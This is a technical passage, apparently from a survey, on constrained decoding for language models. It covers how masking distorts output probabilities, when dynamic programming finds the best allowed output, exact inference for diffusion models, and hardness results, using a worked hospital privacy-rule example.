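Because the step probabilities multiply, masking divides the model's probability for each complete output by the product of the values of m along its path. The exact conditional distribution instead divides every output's probability by the same number, 0.58.

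| Output | Model's probability | Product of m along the path | Probability with masking | Exact conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFD | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.483 |
| NFG | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.310 |
| AFG | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.207 |

The model gave the forbidden reply NFD a probability of 0.42. Masking transfers all of it to NFG, the only allowed reply that begins the same way, whereas the exact conditional distribution shares it among all three allowed replies. Masking satisfies *ChopChop*'s guarantee because no allowed reply became less likely, but AFD went from being more likely than NFG to being less than half as likely as NFG. Masking produces the exact conditional distribution only when the product of m is the same for every allowed output.

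The error can be much larger. If the probability that the model ends a reply with a general remark after naming the patient were 0.001 instead of 0.3, the exact conditional probability of NFG would be about 0.15%, but masking would still produce it 60% of the time.

A better parser cannot fix this, because the mask in the example is already perfect. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a similar case in which the model assigns equal probability to 17 valid strings, but masking does not give each a probability of 1/17. *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that calculating the exact distribution is generally impractical, so methods based on weighted sampling are meant to correct the distortion without it.

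Greedy decoding with a mask has a related problem. It chooses N because 0.6 is more than 0.4, then F, and then has to choose G. The result, NFG, has a probability of 0.18 under the model, although AFD is also allowed and has a probability of 0.28. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* proves that greedy decoding chooses the same tokens with and without a mask until the first one that the mask rejects. Without a mask, the model writes NFD, and the first rejected token is D, so masking changes only the last token. It doesn't undo the choice of N, which had already ruled out AFD. A beam search that kept two prefixes would find AFD here, but in longer texts it can also discard the prefix it needs.

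### Valid output can still be poor

A mask may block what the model was about to write without leading it to a better alternative. In one of *ChopChop*'s tests, a model declared a variable as constant and later started to reassign it. The type rule blocks the reassignment but not the declaration, since a program can declare a constant and never reassign it. The model typically failed to recover from such conflicts. At best it added blank space or comments, and at worst it wrote deeply nested arithmetic until the decoder ran out of time. A loose rule can also accept nonsense. Under a grammar for a small programming language, one model introduced its answer with an English sentence, which counted as a valid series of function calls.

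Output can satisfy the rules and still contradict the request. If a user asks for a laptop with a standard battery and the model first chooses a fast processor, the rules then require more memory, which in turn requires an extended battery. Previti and colleagues collected 98 cases in which the model judged, at some point, that none of the remaining values suited the prompt. When the decoder continued anyway, 92 of the finished outputs conflicted with the prompt, compared with 13 when it went back and revised earlier choices. A second model, acting as judge, counted 90 and 14. Because the researchers selected cases with a known conflict, these numbers don't indicate how common such conflicts are.

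Masking does little harm when the model would mostly have complied anyway. In Asadulaev's extraction tasks, the masked outputs contained all 45 facts that the source texts stated. Masking can also improve accuracy if every correct answer obeys the rule. Collura and colleagues tested TRIDENT on sequences of clothing images that all followed known rules about what people wear together and in what order. TRIDENT raised the share of sequences that the classifier labelled entirely correctly from 64% to as much as 81%.

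### Harms that no formal rule describes

All of these methods need a rule precise enough for a program to apply to text that has not been written yet. Rules against some security flaws come close to this precision. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) uses handwritten rules for 91 coding prompts. The rules are keywords or short templates, such as a check that an array index is within bounds. With them, a small code model had a 51% chance of producing a program that was both secure and correct, compared with 36% for a version trained to write secure code. The remaining failures show that a program can contain the required template and still be insecure or incorrect. Maghera and colleagues also warn that people easily make mistakes when they write such specifications by hand.

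There is no formal rule to compile for many other harms, such as harassment in ordinary words, manipulation, misleading medical advice, and dangerous instructions that a model can phrase in countless ways. Collura and colleagues suggest removing toxic language as a use for TRIDENT. An automaton can exclude a list of slurs, but it can't recognise an insult made of harmless words. Even the hospital rule is formal only if software can recognise both of its elements. A program can match names against patient records, but a reply can identify someone by job and home town, or convey a diagnosis by describing the treatment.

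A learned classifier can judge such cases once the reply is finished, but it has no states or grammar from which to compute whether some continuation would pass. For some harms, knowing this would also help little. A rule that misleading advice must be corrected later is a liveness property, like the rule about a closing warning. While there is room for a correction, a perfect mask would only prevent the model from ending the reply without one.

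## When dynamic programming finds the best allowed output

In the hospital example, a masked greedy decoder returns NFG because it chooses N first and cannot change that choice later. Comparing every complete output would find AFD instead, but with a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens there are 10^400 possible outputs of a hundred tokens. Dynamic programming avoids listing them all by merging prefixes that share a state and keeping only the best prefix for each state. Under certain conditions, the result is provably the best allowed output. If those conditions fail, the procedure can discard the best output without any indication.

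### Merging prefixes that share a state

Suppose a driver wants the shortest route between two cities, and several routes pass through the same town. The roads beyond the town are the same however the driver got there, so only the shortest route to it matters. In decoding, the town corresponds to a state, which summarizes the prefix by recording something about it, such as its latest token or whether the patient's name has appeared.

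For text, the procedure is:

1. Start with the empty prefix, which has probability 1.
2. Extend every kept prefix by every token, multiply the probabilities, and work out the new state.
3. Where several prefixes of the same length reach the same state, keep the most probable and discard the others.
4. Repeat until the outputs are complete, then return the most probable allowed one that remains.

In symbols, let V_t(s) be the probability of the best prefix of t tokens that ends in state s. Then

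V_{t+1}(s′) = the largest value of V_t(s) × p(a | s), over all states s and tokens a that lead to s′

For each state, the program also stores a backpointer to the state before it so that it can reconstruct the best output. With 1,000 states and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, each step takes at most ten million multiplications, and the number of steps doubles if the text is twice as long.

Unlike beam search, dynamic programming compares prefixes only if they are in the same state. It therefore finds the best allowed output if prefixes in the same state have the same allowed continuations, with the same scores.

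### The principle of optimality and monotonicity

Richard Bellman created dynamic programming for multi-stage decision processes (Bellman, 1954, *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*), in which someone repeatedly acts on a system described by a set of state variables. The method relies on the principle of optimality. In an optimal sequence of decisions, whatever the first state and first decision are, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state that the first decision produces.

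*Extensions of the Dynamic Programming Framework* (Jones and Peet, 2018) formally defines the principle of optimality. A problem satisfies the principle if, whenever a sequence of decisions is optimal from time t, the remainder of the sequence from any later time s is also optimal for the problem that starts at s in the state reached by then. The paper proves that the principle holds whenever the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual steps. If a lower-cost ending existed, swapping it in would lower the total cost, so the original sequence could not have been optimal.

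Bellman's recursion runs backwards from the end, whereas a decoder usually builds text forwards. The corresponding condition for prefixes is monotonicity. Let u and v be prefixes of the same length in the same state. For every continuation w,

if score(u) ≥ score(v), then score(uw) ≥ score(vw)

The score of an unfinished prefix is its probability. The score of a complete output is its probability if the output is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden. When monotonicity holds, discarding v does not lower the best achievable score, because for any output that begins with v, some output that begins with u scores at least as high. Monotonicity holds if the state determines both the probabilities of all later tokens and which continuations are allowed.

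Mitten (1964), Karp and Held (1967) and Morin (1982) worked on stating precisely when dynamic programming finds an optimal solution, with Karp and Held considering processes with finitely many states. In *Elements of sequential decision processes* (1966), Denardo requires that a higher return from future states never lower the present return. He proved that if this condition holds, a single policy is optimal for all states. *From Dynamic Programs to Greedy Algorithms* (2025) treats the principle of optimality as a monotonicity property, under which better solutions to the parts cannot make the whole worse.

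The two conditions differ slightly when there are ties. Suppose a system wants to minimise the toxicity score of the worst sentence in a reply, and the first sentence unavoidably scores 0.6. Any ending whose sentences all score at most 0.6 then gives an optimal reply, even if another ending would score lower. An optimal reply can therefore contain a suboptimal ending, which violates the definition above. Monotonicity still holds, because replacing an ending with a better one never makes the reply worse, and dynamic programming still finds an optimal reply. Only strict monotonicity, under which a better part always makes the whole strictly better, guarantees that every part of every optimal solution is optimal.

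Conditions like these are easy to get wrong. *Sufficient and necessary conditions for Dynamic Programming in Valuation-Based Systems* (Roca-Lacostena, Cerquides and Pouly, 2015) gives counterexamples to a central theorem in what was then the most general algebraic theory of dynamic programming. Most of the theory still held, but some results needed extra conditions.

### How the wrong state loses the best output

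In the hospital example, using only the latest token as the state makes the algorithm miss the best allowed output, even though the model's next-token probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. After the first step, N (0.6) and A (0.4) are in different states, so the algorithm keeps both. After the second step, NF and AF both end in F, so it keeps NF (0.6) and discards AF (0.4). NF can continue only to NFD, which is forbidden, or NFG. The algorithm therefore returns NFG, with probability 0.18, and can no longer reach AFD, which is allowed and has probability 0.28.

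The example violates monotonicity. NF scores higher than AF in state F, but adding D reverses the order, because NFD scores 0 and AFD scores 0.28. The hospital rule is path-dependent because whether D is acceptable depends on how the text reached F, which the state F does not record.

Unlike masked greedy decoding, dynamic programming keeps both options after the first step. It discards the better one only when the two paths merge, so a mask at the third step does not help. If the rule also required every reply to state a diagnosis, the algorithm would wrongly report that no allowed reply existed.

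Without monotonicity, the algorithm can still return the correct answer, depending on the probabilities. Run backwards from the end, it compares the two endings that follow F, keeps D (0.7) and discards G (0.3). It then looks for the best opening, finds that N would break the rule, and returns AFD, which is correct. But if the model named the patient 90% of the time, the backward version would still return AFD, now with a probability of only 0.07, and miss NFG, with 0.27. Monotonicity is sufficient for a correct result but not necessary, as *Generalized dynamic programming for multicriteria optimization* (1990) establishes for problems with several objectives.

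One might conclude that the principle of optimality is simply false for problems like this. Sniedovich (1986), in *A new look at Bellman's principle of optimality*, argues that many writers misread the principle because they overlooked the special features of the model for which Bellman stated it. As Sniedovich and Lew (2006), in *Dynamic Programming*, explain, that model has no costs or rewards along the way. The process passes through its stages, and the only reward depends on the final state. If f_j(s) is the largest reward obtainable from state s at stage j, then

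f_j(s) = the largest value of f_{j+1}(s′), over all states s′ that one decision can reach from s

In this model the principle is almost self-evident, because nothing about the past can affect the reward except through the state.

To put the hospital problem in this form, we need a final state that determines whether the reply is allowed and how probable it is. The latest token determines neither, since a reply that ends in D may be NFD or AFD. On Sniedovich's account, the fault therefore lies in the choice of state and not in the principle. Bellman anticipated this difficulty in a 1957 passage that Sniedovich and Lew quote, where he notes that the problem sometimes determines the state variables, but at other times the analyst has to construct them, often by trial and error.

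### Criteria that keep the order of prefixes

Sums and products are the simplest cases. If two prefixes share a state and one has the lower total cost, adding the same further cost to both keeps their order. So does multiplying two probabilities by the same number. Taking the maximum, as in the toxicity example, never reverses the order, although it may make the two prefixes tie.

*A Generalization of Bellman's Equation* (Jones and Peet, 2020) describes the whole class. The total cost must be a nested series of functions, one per step. Each function takes the cost of all later steps as an input and never falls when that input rises. Under mild technical conditions, a modified version of Bellman's recursion then finds an optimal solution without enlarging the state. The class includes sums, maxima and the time taken to reach a target. Jones and Peet use the recursion to steer a simulated car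 around obstacles and to find the starting points from which a system can stay within its safety limits.

Two criteria that each meet the condition can fail it when combined. In their 2018 paper, Jones and Peet give a counterexample in which the objective to minimize is a sum plus the maximum level of some quantity. In one numerical version, raising the level from 0 to 2 at the last step lowers the sum by 1. Viewed alone, the last step isn't worth taking, because it also raises the maximum by 2. But in the optimal sequence the level has already reached 2 and come down again, so the step doesn't raise the maximum. A text generator would have the same problem if it added up a penalty for each token and then another for the most toxic sentence, because after one very toxic sentence, a second that was no more toxic wouldn't increase the toxicity penalty.

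Ratios are unreliable as well. Suppose a system prefers replies with a larger share of sourced claims. One prefix has a single claim, which is sourced, and another has ten claims, eight of them sourced. The first scores higher, 100% to 80%. If each then adds one unsourced claim, the first falls to 50% and the second only to 73%.

Dynamic programming can miss the best allowed output when a constraint limits a total that the state doesn't record. For example, if a reply may contain at most two identifying details, the search would keep a prefix with probability 0.3 that has used both over a prefix in the same state with probability 0.2 that has used none. But if the rest of the reply needs another detail, only the second prefix can continue. When constraints limit several totals at once, such as details, length and dosage figures, there may be no single prefix that is best for every continuation.

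*Efficient Interactive Methods for a Class of Multiattribute Shortest Path Problems* shows that, under common conditions, the principle of optimality holds for route planning with several attributes if and only if a linear function of the attributes can represent the preferences. A decoder that subtracts a fixed penalty from the log-probability for each identifying detail meets this requirement, because log-probabilities add up where probabilities multiply. A strict limit of two details does not, because the first two details have no effect and the third rules the reply out. Developers can replace the limit with the penalty and keep the simple algorithm, but the decoder may then choose a reply with three details if it is probable enough.

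Rules against repetition are the hardest case. The classic example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once. Two partial tours of the same length that end in the same city may have visited different cities, so they may have different cities left to visit. Similarly, if a reply must never give the same piece of advice twice, the advice it can still give depends on the advice it has already given.

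### Adding memory to the state

The first repair is to add the missing information to the state. For the hospital rule, this is again the single bit for the patient's name.

| After step | Kept when the state is the latest token | Kept when the state also records the name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N (0.6), A (0.4) | N (0.6), A (0.4) |
| 2 | NF (0.6) | NF (0.6), AF (0.4) |
| 3 | NFG (0.18) | AFD (0.28), NFG (0.18), AFG (0.12) |

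NF and AF no longer share a state, so the algorithm keeps both and returns AFD. With so few tokens, it saves no work over listing all the outputs. But if the filler were a hundred words long, and each word were a choice between two alternatives with fixed probabilities, there would be about 10^30 fillers, and the algorithm would still keep only a handful of prefixes at each step.

Jones and Peet's 2018 paper gives a general method, called state augmentation, that adds a running summary of the earlier steps to the state. It applies to any forward-separable objective, meaning one that a program can compute by updating such a summary at each step and reading off the result at the end. In the paper's counterexample, the summary is the highest level so far. For the share of claims with sources, it is the number of claims so far and the number of those with sources.

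Jones and Peet prove that the enlarged problem satisfies the principle of optimality and that its solutions solve the original problem. Almost any objective is forward-separable in this sense, because in the worst case the summary can be the entire history. A summary that large guarantees correctness but removes the benefit of merging, so they single out the objectives for which the summary stays small.

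A program can store only a finite number of values, so it has to round summaries that can take any value in a range, such as an accumulated toxicity score. Jones and Peet show that the solutions approach the optimum as the grid of values becomes finer. For a strict limit, a developer can round every contribution upwards. The program then never accepts a reply over the limit, but it may reject some replies just under it.

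Raghavendran and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Artificial Rosetta Stone*, prove a version that applies directly to sequences of symbols. They reconstruct missing notes in fragments of Hindustani music, where a set of explicit rules determines which melodies are admissible. Their theorem has three assumptions:

- The sequence has a finite length T.
- The probability of each symbol depends only on the previous k symbols. This is called an order-k model.
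- A finite state, updated deterministically after each symbol, is enough to check the rules.

Dynamic programming over combinations of the last k symbols and the state of the rules then finds the most probable allowed sequence, if one exists. The proof is by induction on length. If the table holds the most probable prefix for every combination at one step, then extending those prefixes by every symbol and keeping the most probable one for each new combination gives the correct table for the next step.

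For N symbols, T steps, and rules that need no memory beyond the last k symbols, the running time is O(TN^(k+1)), because at each step the algorithm considers up to N^k contexts and the N symbols that could follow each one. The scores for two successive steps take memory proportional to N^k, and the backpointers take about that much for every step. With seven notes and k = 3, there are 343 contexts and 2,401 possible extensions per step, which is trivial. With a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens, even k = 2 gives 100 million contexts and a trillion extensions per step.

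If an exact search finds no sequence, then no sequence that satisfies the rules has a probability above zero. When a beam search finds nothing, an allowed output may still exist, because the beam may have discarded it. Raghavendran and Bhattacharjee regard an empty result from an exact search as a legitimate finding that a system should report. They also warn that a model may give a transition zero probability only because it never occurred in the training data, and the algorithm then treats it as forbidden.

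The result is optimal only for the probabilities the algorithm uses. If these approximate another model's probabilities, that model's best output may be different. Raghavendran and Bhattacharjee show that the best output stays the same if the error in every sequence's log-probability is less than half the gap between the best sequence and the second best. In the hospital example, the gap between AFD and NFG is ln(0.28/0.18) ≈ 0.44, so errors below 0.22 don't change the best output. But an error of 0.01 per token can add up to 2 over 200 tokens, so it is risky to substitute a short-memory model for a neural one, whose probabilities can depend on the whole prefix.

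### Combining the model with the rule

If finite automata can represent both the model and the constraint, the product construction is a standard way to build the enlarged state. Each enlarged state is a pair (m, c) of a model state m and a constraint state c. Every token updates both. The token's probability comes from m, and the final c determines whether the output is allowed. Dynamic programming over the pairs finds the best allowed output.

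The number of pairs is at most the number of model states times the number of constraint states. Each additional rule multiplies this maximum again. The table gives the factor for several rules, assuming that software can recognise the relevant content.

| Rule | What the state must record | Multiplies the number of states by up to |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis after the patient's name | Whether the name has appeared | 2 |
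| At most two identifying details | How many have appeared | 3 |
| At least 80% of up to 100 claims have sources | Number of claims and number with sources | 5,151 |
| None of 20 pieces of advice appears twice | Which ones have appeared | about 1 million |
| No diagnosis of any of 30 patients after that patient's name | Which names have appeared | about 1 billion |

The last two factors are 2^20 and 2^30. Each additional item doubles the number of states, because the program must distinguish every possible combination of past events. For the travelling salesman problem with n cities, Sniedovich and Lew give the number of states as n2^n, which is about 21 million for 20 cities.

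Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. Sniedovich and Lew stress that the difficulty comes from the number of distinct states, not the number of variables describing them, so packing the same information into fewer variables does not help. Changing the formulation sometimes helps. They describe two versions of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The running time grows with the square of the limit in one version and in proportion to the limit in the other. Restricting the problem can also help. For example, some special cases of the travelling salesman problem take only linear time. Similarly, enforcing a rule against repeating any of the last three pieces of advice takes far less memory than enforcing a rule against ever repeating one.

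### Keeping several prefixes per state

The second repair leaves the states unchanged but keeps more than one prefix for each state. Carraway, Morin and Moskowitz (1989), in *Generalized Dynamic Programming for Stochastic Combinatorial Optimization*, developed this method for problems with random quantities, where monotonicity often fails.

Suppose a traveller wants the best chance of arriving within 100 minutes. One partial route always takes 60 minutes, while another takes 50 or 80 with equal probability. If the rest of the journey takes 40 minutes, the first route is certain to be on time and the second has a 50% chance. If the rest takes 50 minutes, the first route is certain to be late and the second still has a 50% chance. An algorithm that keeps only one of these partial routes may therefore discard the better one.

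Generalized dynamic programming replaces the single ranking with a local preference relation, which gives each state its own rule for when one partial solution may eliminate another. For a decoder, the relation may prefer prefix u to prefix v only if uw is at least as good as vw for every continuation w. The algorithm discards v if it finds such a u and otherwise keeps both, so it returns an optimal solution even without monotonicity. Sniedovich had shown that an earlier algorithm for a travelling salesman problem with random quantities could return a suboptimal tour, and Carraway and colleagues used generalized dynamic programming to correct it.

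In the hospital example, the algorithm keeps both prefixes at F because NF leads to the better reply if G follows, by 0.18 to 0.12, and AF leads to the better one if D follows. It returns AFD. If the model named the patient only 30% of the time, AF would be more probable than NF and would also permit every continuation that NF permits, so the algorithm could discard NF at once. State augmentation would keep both prefixes because their states differ.

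The same idea works for limits on totals. The algorithm can discard a prefix if another in the same state is at least as probable and has used no more of any allowance. Suppose three prefixes in the same state have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and contain two, one and two identifying details. The first rules out the third but not the second, which contains fewer details. Under a limit of two details, the algorithm never needs to keep more than three prefixes per state, one for each possible count.

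Carraway's doctoral thesis, *Multicriteria Finite Dynamic Programming*, extends the approach to several objectives and shows that ordinary dynamic programming is the special case in which every state uses the overall ranking. It builds on the more general idea of preference in Mitten's paper *Preference Order Dynamic Programming*, which replaced numerical objectives with preference relations and gave conditions under which the usual recursion remains correct. Carraway found that conditions sufficient for monotonicity are fairly restrictive in practice. In *Generalized dynamic programming for multicriteria optimization*, Carraway, Morin and Moskowitz (1990) likewise argue that dynamic programming is rarely used for several criteria because such problems easily violate monotonicity.

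However, the method does not supply the local preference relation, so someone has to define it for each application and show that no continuation can reverse its preferences. A relation that eliminates too many prefixes can lose the best output, as ordinary dynamic programming can. If it eliminates too few, the algorithm still finds the best output but runs slowly, and if it eliminates none, the algorithm lists every output. Keeping a fixed number of prefixes per state, as some algorithms for K-best lists do, limits this growth but does not by itself guarantee the best output.

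### Exact inference within one step of a diffusion model

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several positions at a time, whereas most language models write from left to right. At each denoising step, the network predicts a probability distribution for every position. The model draws a token for each position independently, keeps some of the tokens, blanks out the rest and predicts again. Because the draws are independent, the distribution over whole sequences at each step is factorised, meaning that the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

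Token masking does not work here because the diffusion model draws tokens for several positions at once, independently of each other. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of two-character numbers such as "1." and ".1". Either position can hold the decimal point, but independent draws can put a point in both, which is not a valid number.

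The independence that causes this problem also makes an exact solution possible. Since the prediction at one position does not depend on the tokens drawn at others, the only memory the algorithm needs is the state of the constraint. Let p_i(v) be the predicted probability of token v at position i. Working backwards from the end, the algorithm calculates

β_i(s) = sum over all tokens v of p_i(v) × β_{i+1}(the state that v leads to from s)

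After the last position, β is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. For a deterministic automaton, in which each token leads to exactly one next state, β_i(s) is the continuation probability from state s. The algorithm then samples from left to right and weights each token by the β of the state it leads to, which gives the exact conditional distribution for that step. Replacing the sum with a maximum gives the best allowed sequence.

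If a diffusion model filled in the whole hospital reply in one step, using the example's probabilities, the algorithm would choose N 31% of the time, the same rate as exact sampling.

Dang and Ermon tested the method on two models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. On the live part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, the method raised Dream's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding, and from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling. Every output had the required format.

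A straightforward implementation more than doubled the running time because it processes the positions one at a time. Dang and Ermon therefore compute the automaton's transitions over spans of two, four, eight and more tokens, choose a state in the middle of the text, and process the two halves in parallel. This takes more arithmetic but far fewer sequential steps. On 200 function-calling problems, the parallel version added only 4% to the running time, while accuracy rose from 67.5% to 79.2%.

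The size of the automaton still limits which rules the method can enforce. For Sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid, Dang and Ermon used an automaton with 21 states, which checks the format and preserves the given digits. Enforcing the rules for rows, columns and boxes would have required an exponentially larger automaton. Dream's accuracy with greedy decoding nevertheless rose from 36.4% to 92.4%. The remaining 7.6% of answers had the right format but were wrong.

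For database queries, a deterministic automaton would also have been too large, so Dang and Ermon used a nondeterministic one, in which a token can lead to several states. It accepts the same outputs, but some of them by more than one path, and the algorithm gives those outputs extra weight. Every sampled output is still valid, but the sampling is no longer exact, even within a step.

An algorithm that is exact within each step is also not exact for the model's distribution over finished texts, because the network revises its predictions as it fills in the text. Dang and Ermon state that sampling from that distribution under a constraint remains intractable. Suppose a diagnosis follows with probability 0.9 if the reply names the patient and 0.4 if it does not. Before either choice, the network can still predict 0.6 for N and 0.7 for D, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. If the first step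 fixes only the first position, the algorithm chooses N 31% of the time, as before. Under the model's actual distribution, the allowed replies are NFG (0.06), AFD (0.16) and AFG (0.24), so N should appear in 0.06 / 0.46, or about 13%, of them.

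## Why exact search and exact conditioning are hard for language models

Dynamic programming works well when the model and the rule both have a small state. The hospital rule has a small state, but a large language model's next-token probabilities can depend on the entire prefix. Two prefixes with the same constraint state may therefore continue very differently, so the algorithm can't safely merge them. Pachet and Roy prove that, for autoregressive models in general, no efficient method of any kind can find the most probable output, or compute the allowed mass of even some very simple rules, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

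### Why the constraint state is not enough

Suppose the filler in the hospital example has two wordings, F with probability 0.6 and F′ with probability 0.4. After an anonymous opening, the model gives a diagnosis with probability 0.5 if it used F and 0.9 if it used F′. Everything else stays as before.

After the second step, AF has probability 0.24 and AF′ has 0.16. Neither names the patient, so they share a constraint state, and the algorithm keeps only AF. The best allowed reply is AF′D, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144, but it begins with the discarded prefix. The best reply the algorithm can still find has probability 0.12.

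Exact sampling has the same problem. If the model followed NF with a general remark 30% of the time and NF′ 10% of the time, no single continuation probability for their shared state would be correct for both prefixes.

Adding the filler's wording to the state fixes this example. But in a real model, any earlier word may affect any later one, so only the whole prefix is certain to be a sufficient state. With the whole prefix as the state, dynamic programming saves no work over listing every output.

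### A logic puzzle inside a language model

Perhaps some cleverer algorithm could avoid the list. To show that this is unlikely, Pachet and Roy use Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Take this formula with two variables:

(v₁ or v₂) and (not v₁ or not v₂)

The formula is true when exactly one of its two variables is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the satisfying assignments are 01 and 10. Checking one assignment is quick, but m variables have 2^m assignments, which is about 10^15 for 50 variables. No known algorithm is fast for every formula. "Fast" means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

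NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. SAT is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that it has no polynomial-time algorithm, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. To prove that another problem is NP-hard, one can show that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for SAT.

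Pachet and Roy turn any formula with m variables into a small language model:

1. The first m tokens are each 0 or 1, with probability 1/2, and together they spell out an assignment.
2. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the end-of-sequence token follows with probability 1.
3. Otherwise, the model adds one of two extra tokens, b₀ or b₁, with probability 1/2 each, and then ends.

For the formula above, the model has six possible outputs:

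| Assignment | Satisfies the formula? | Complete outputs | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | no | 00b₀, 00b₁ | 1/8 |
| 01 | yes | 01 | 1/4 |
| 10 | yes | 10 | 1/4 |
| 11 | no | 11b₀, 11b₁ | 1/8 |

A satisfying assignment ends one token earlier than any output that begins with an unsatisfying one, which makes it twice as probable. The most probable output is therefore a satisfying assignment if the formula has one, and otherwise contains an extra token. An algorithm that always found the most probable output would solve SAT, so finding that output is NP-hard.

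Running this model is easy, since the main work at any step is testing one assignment. Finding the best output is hard with or without a constraint. If the output must end right after the first m tokens, finding the best allowed output still solves SAT. The same holds for a required number of syllables, because if every token has one syllable, requiring m syllables is the same as requiring m tokens.

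### Counting solutions

The same model shows why the allowed mass is hard to compute. Let L = m + 1, counting the end-of-sequence token, and allow only outputs of exactly L tokens. These are the satisfying assignments, each with probability 1/2^m, so

Z = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2^m

In the example, Z is 2/4 = 0.5. Multiplying Z by 2^m gives the number of satisfying assignments. Counting these assignments is #P-hard, so computing Z exactly is too. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P (pronounced "sharp P"), a class of problems that ask how many solutions there are. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since the count also answers that question.

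Choosing each token with its exact conditional probability requires the continuation probabilities, and computing them here also means counting the completions that satisfy the formula. The prefix 0 has a continuation probability of 0.5 because one of its two completions, 01, satisfies the formula. The continuation probability is 0 for the prefix 00 and 1 for 01, but an automaton for the length rule puts both prefixes in the same state because both are two tokens long and must now end.

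That automaton needs little more than a counter up to L, so a regular rule can be intractable for a general autoregressive model even when its automaton is tiny. The common rule that an output may have at most L tokens gives the same Z in this model, so it is #P-hard in general to compute the exact probability that a reply will finish within its token limit.

Conditioning on the start of a text is easy. If a reply must open with a given sentence, the decoder can insert that sentence and sample the rest from the model, which gives an exact sample from the conditional distribution. Conditioning on the ending is harder. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that must end in "dog", where exact conditioning requires the total probability of all sentences with that ending. Filling a gap in the middle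 of a text raises the same difficulty, because the words after the gap are a required ending for whatever the model puts there.

### Models for which the exact answer is feasible

Exact conditioning is easier when the model has a small state. In a Markov model, the next token depends only on the previous K tokens, for some fixed K. *Exact Sampling for Regular and Markov Constraints With Belief Propagation* (Papadopoulos, Pachet and colleagues, 2015) combines such a model with an automaton and samples from the exact conditional distribution. *Exact Regular-Constrained Variable-Order Markov Generation via Sparse Context-State Belief Propagation* (2026) extends exact inference to models that use the longest context available at each point, without creating a state for every possible combination of K tokens.

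A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes at random among a fixed number of values, and each token depends on the current value. Sun and Meel (2026) report in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* that earlier methods compute the probability of compliance exactly and efficiently for such models when the rule is a deterministic automaton. For a nondeterministic automaton, exact counting is #P-complete because one text can have several accepting paths but must count only once. Sun and Meel use random sampling to approximate the answer in polynomial time, with a chosen accuracy and probability of success.

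Finding the most probable text is harder for models with hidden states. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) compares two kinds of probabilistic automata. If each text has only one path through the automaton, a shortest-path algorithm finds the most probable text. If a text can have several paths, as in a hidden Markov model, its probability is the sum over all of them. The most probable path is still easy to find, but it may not produce the most probable text, and finding that text is NP-complete.

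| Model | Rule | Finding the best allowed output | Computing the allowed mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | Deterministic automaton | Efficient | Efficient |
| Hidden Markov | Deterministic automaton | NP-hard | Efficient |
| Hidden Markov | Nondeterministic automaton | NP-hard | #P-hard exactly, efficient to approximate |
| General autoregressive | Fixed length | NP-hard | #P-hard |

An algorithm that is efficient relative to the number of states can still be slow, because that number can be enormous. Even if the model is simple, the rule also needs a small state. *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints* (Rivaud and Pachet, 2017) shows that sampling from a Markov model becomes #P-complete when the rule requires certain pairs of positions to hold the same token, or requires the text to follow a given grammar, although special cases of both remain tractable.

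A learned classifier is a particularly difficult rule to enforce. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, point out that there is no known efficient way to reuse a neural classifier's calculation on a prefix to update its verdict when a token is added. With such a rule, neither the model nor the rule has a small state that summarizes the prefix.

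### Earlier hardness results

These theorems have precedents in work on logic and probability. In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, Roth (1993) proved that counting satisfying assignments is intractable even for some kinds of formula whose satisfiability is easy to decide, and that for most of these kinds even approximating the count is intractable. Suppose a reply includes or omits each of many facts at random, with equal probability, and the hospital forbids certain pairs of facts. Finding an allowed reply is easy, because a reply that omits every fact is allowed. Computing the allowed mass requires counting the combinations that avoid every forbidden pair, a problem of the kind Roth studied. The difficulty comes entirely from the rules, because each fact is included independently of the others.

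Chen and colleagues showed that for recurrent neural networks, an older type of neural language model, no algorithm can always determine whether at least one text has a probability above a given threshold. Such an algorithm does exist if the network's probabilities over finite texts sum to 1, but the most probable text may be longer than any computable bound. With a reasonable limit on length, the problem becomes NP-complete, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest probability on every network.

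*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) examines what autoregressive models can represent. It considers texts that consist of a formula followed by one of its satisfying assignments. A program can easily check such a text. But to generate one from left to right, a model must determine after the formula whether the next token can be 1, that is, whether some satisfying assignment makes the first variable true. Determining this for every formula would solve SAT.

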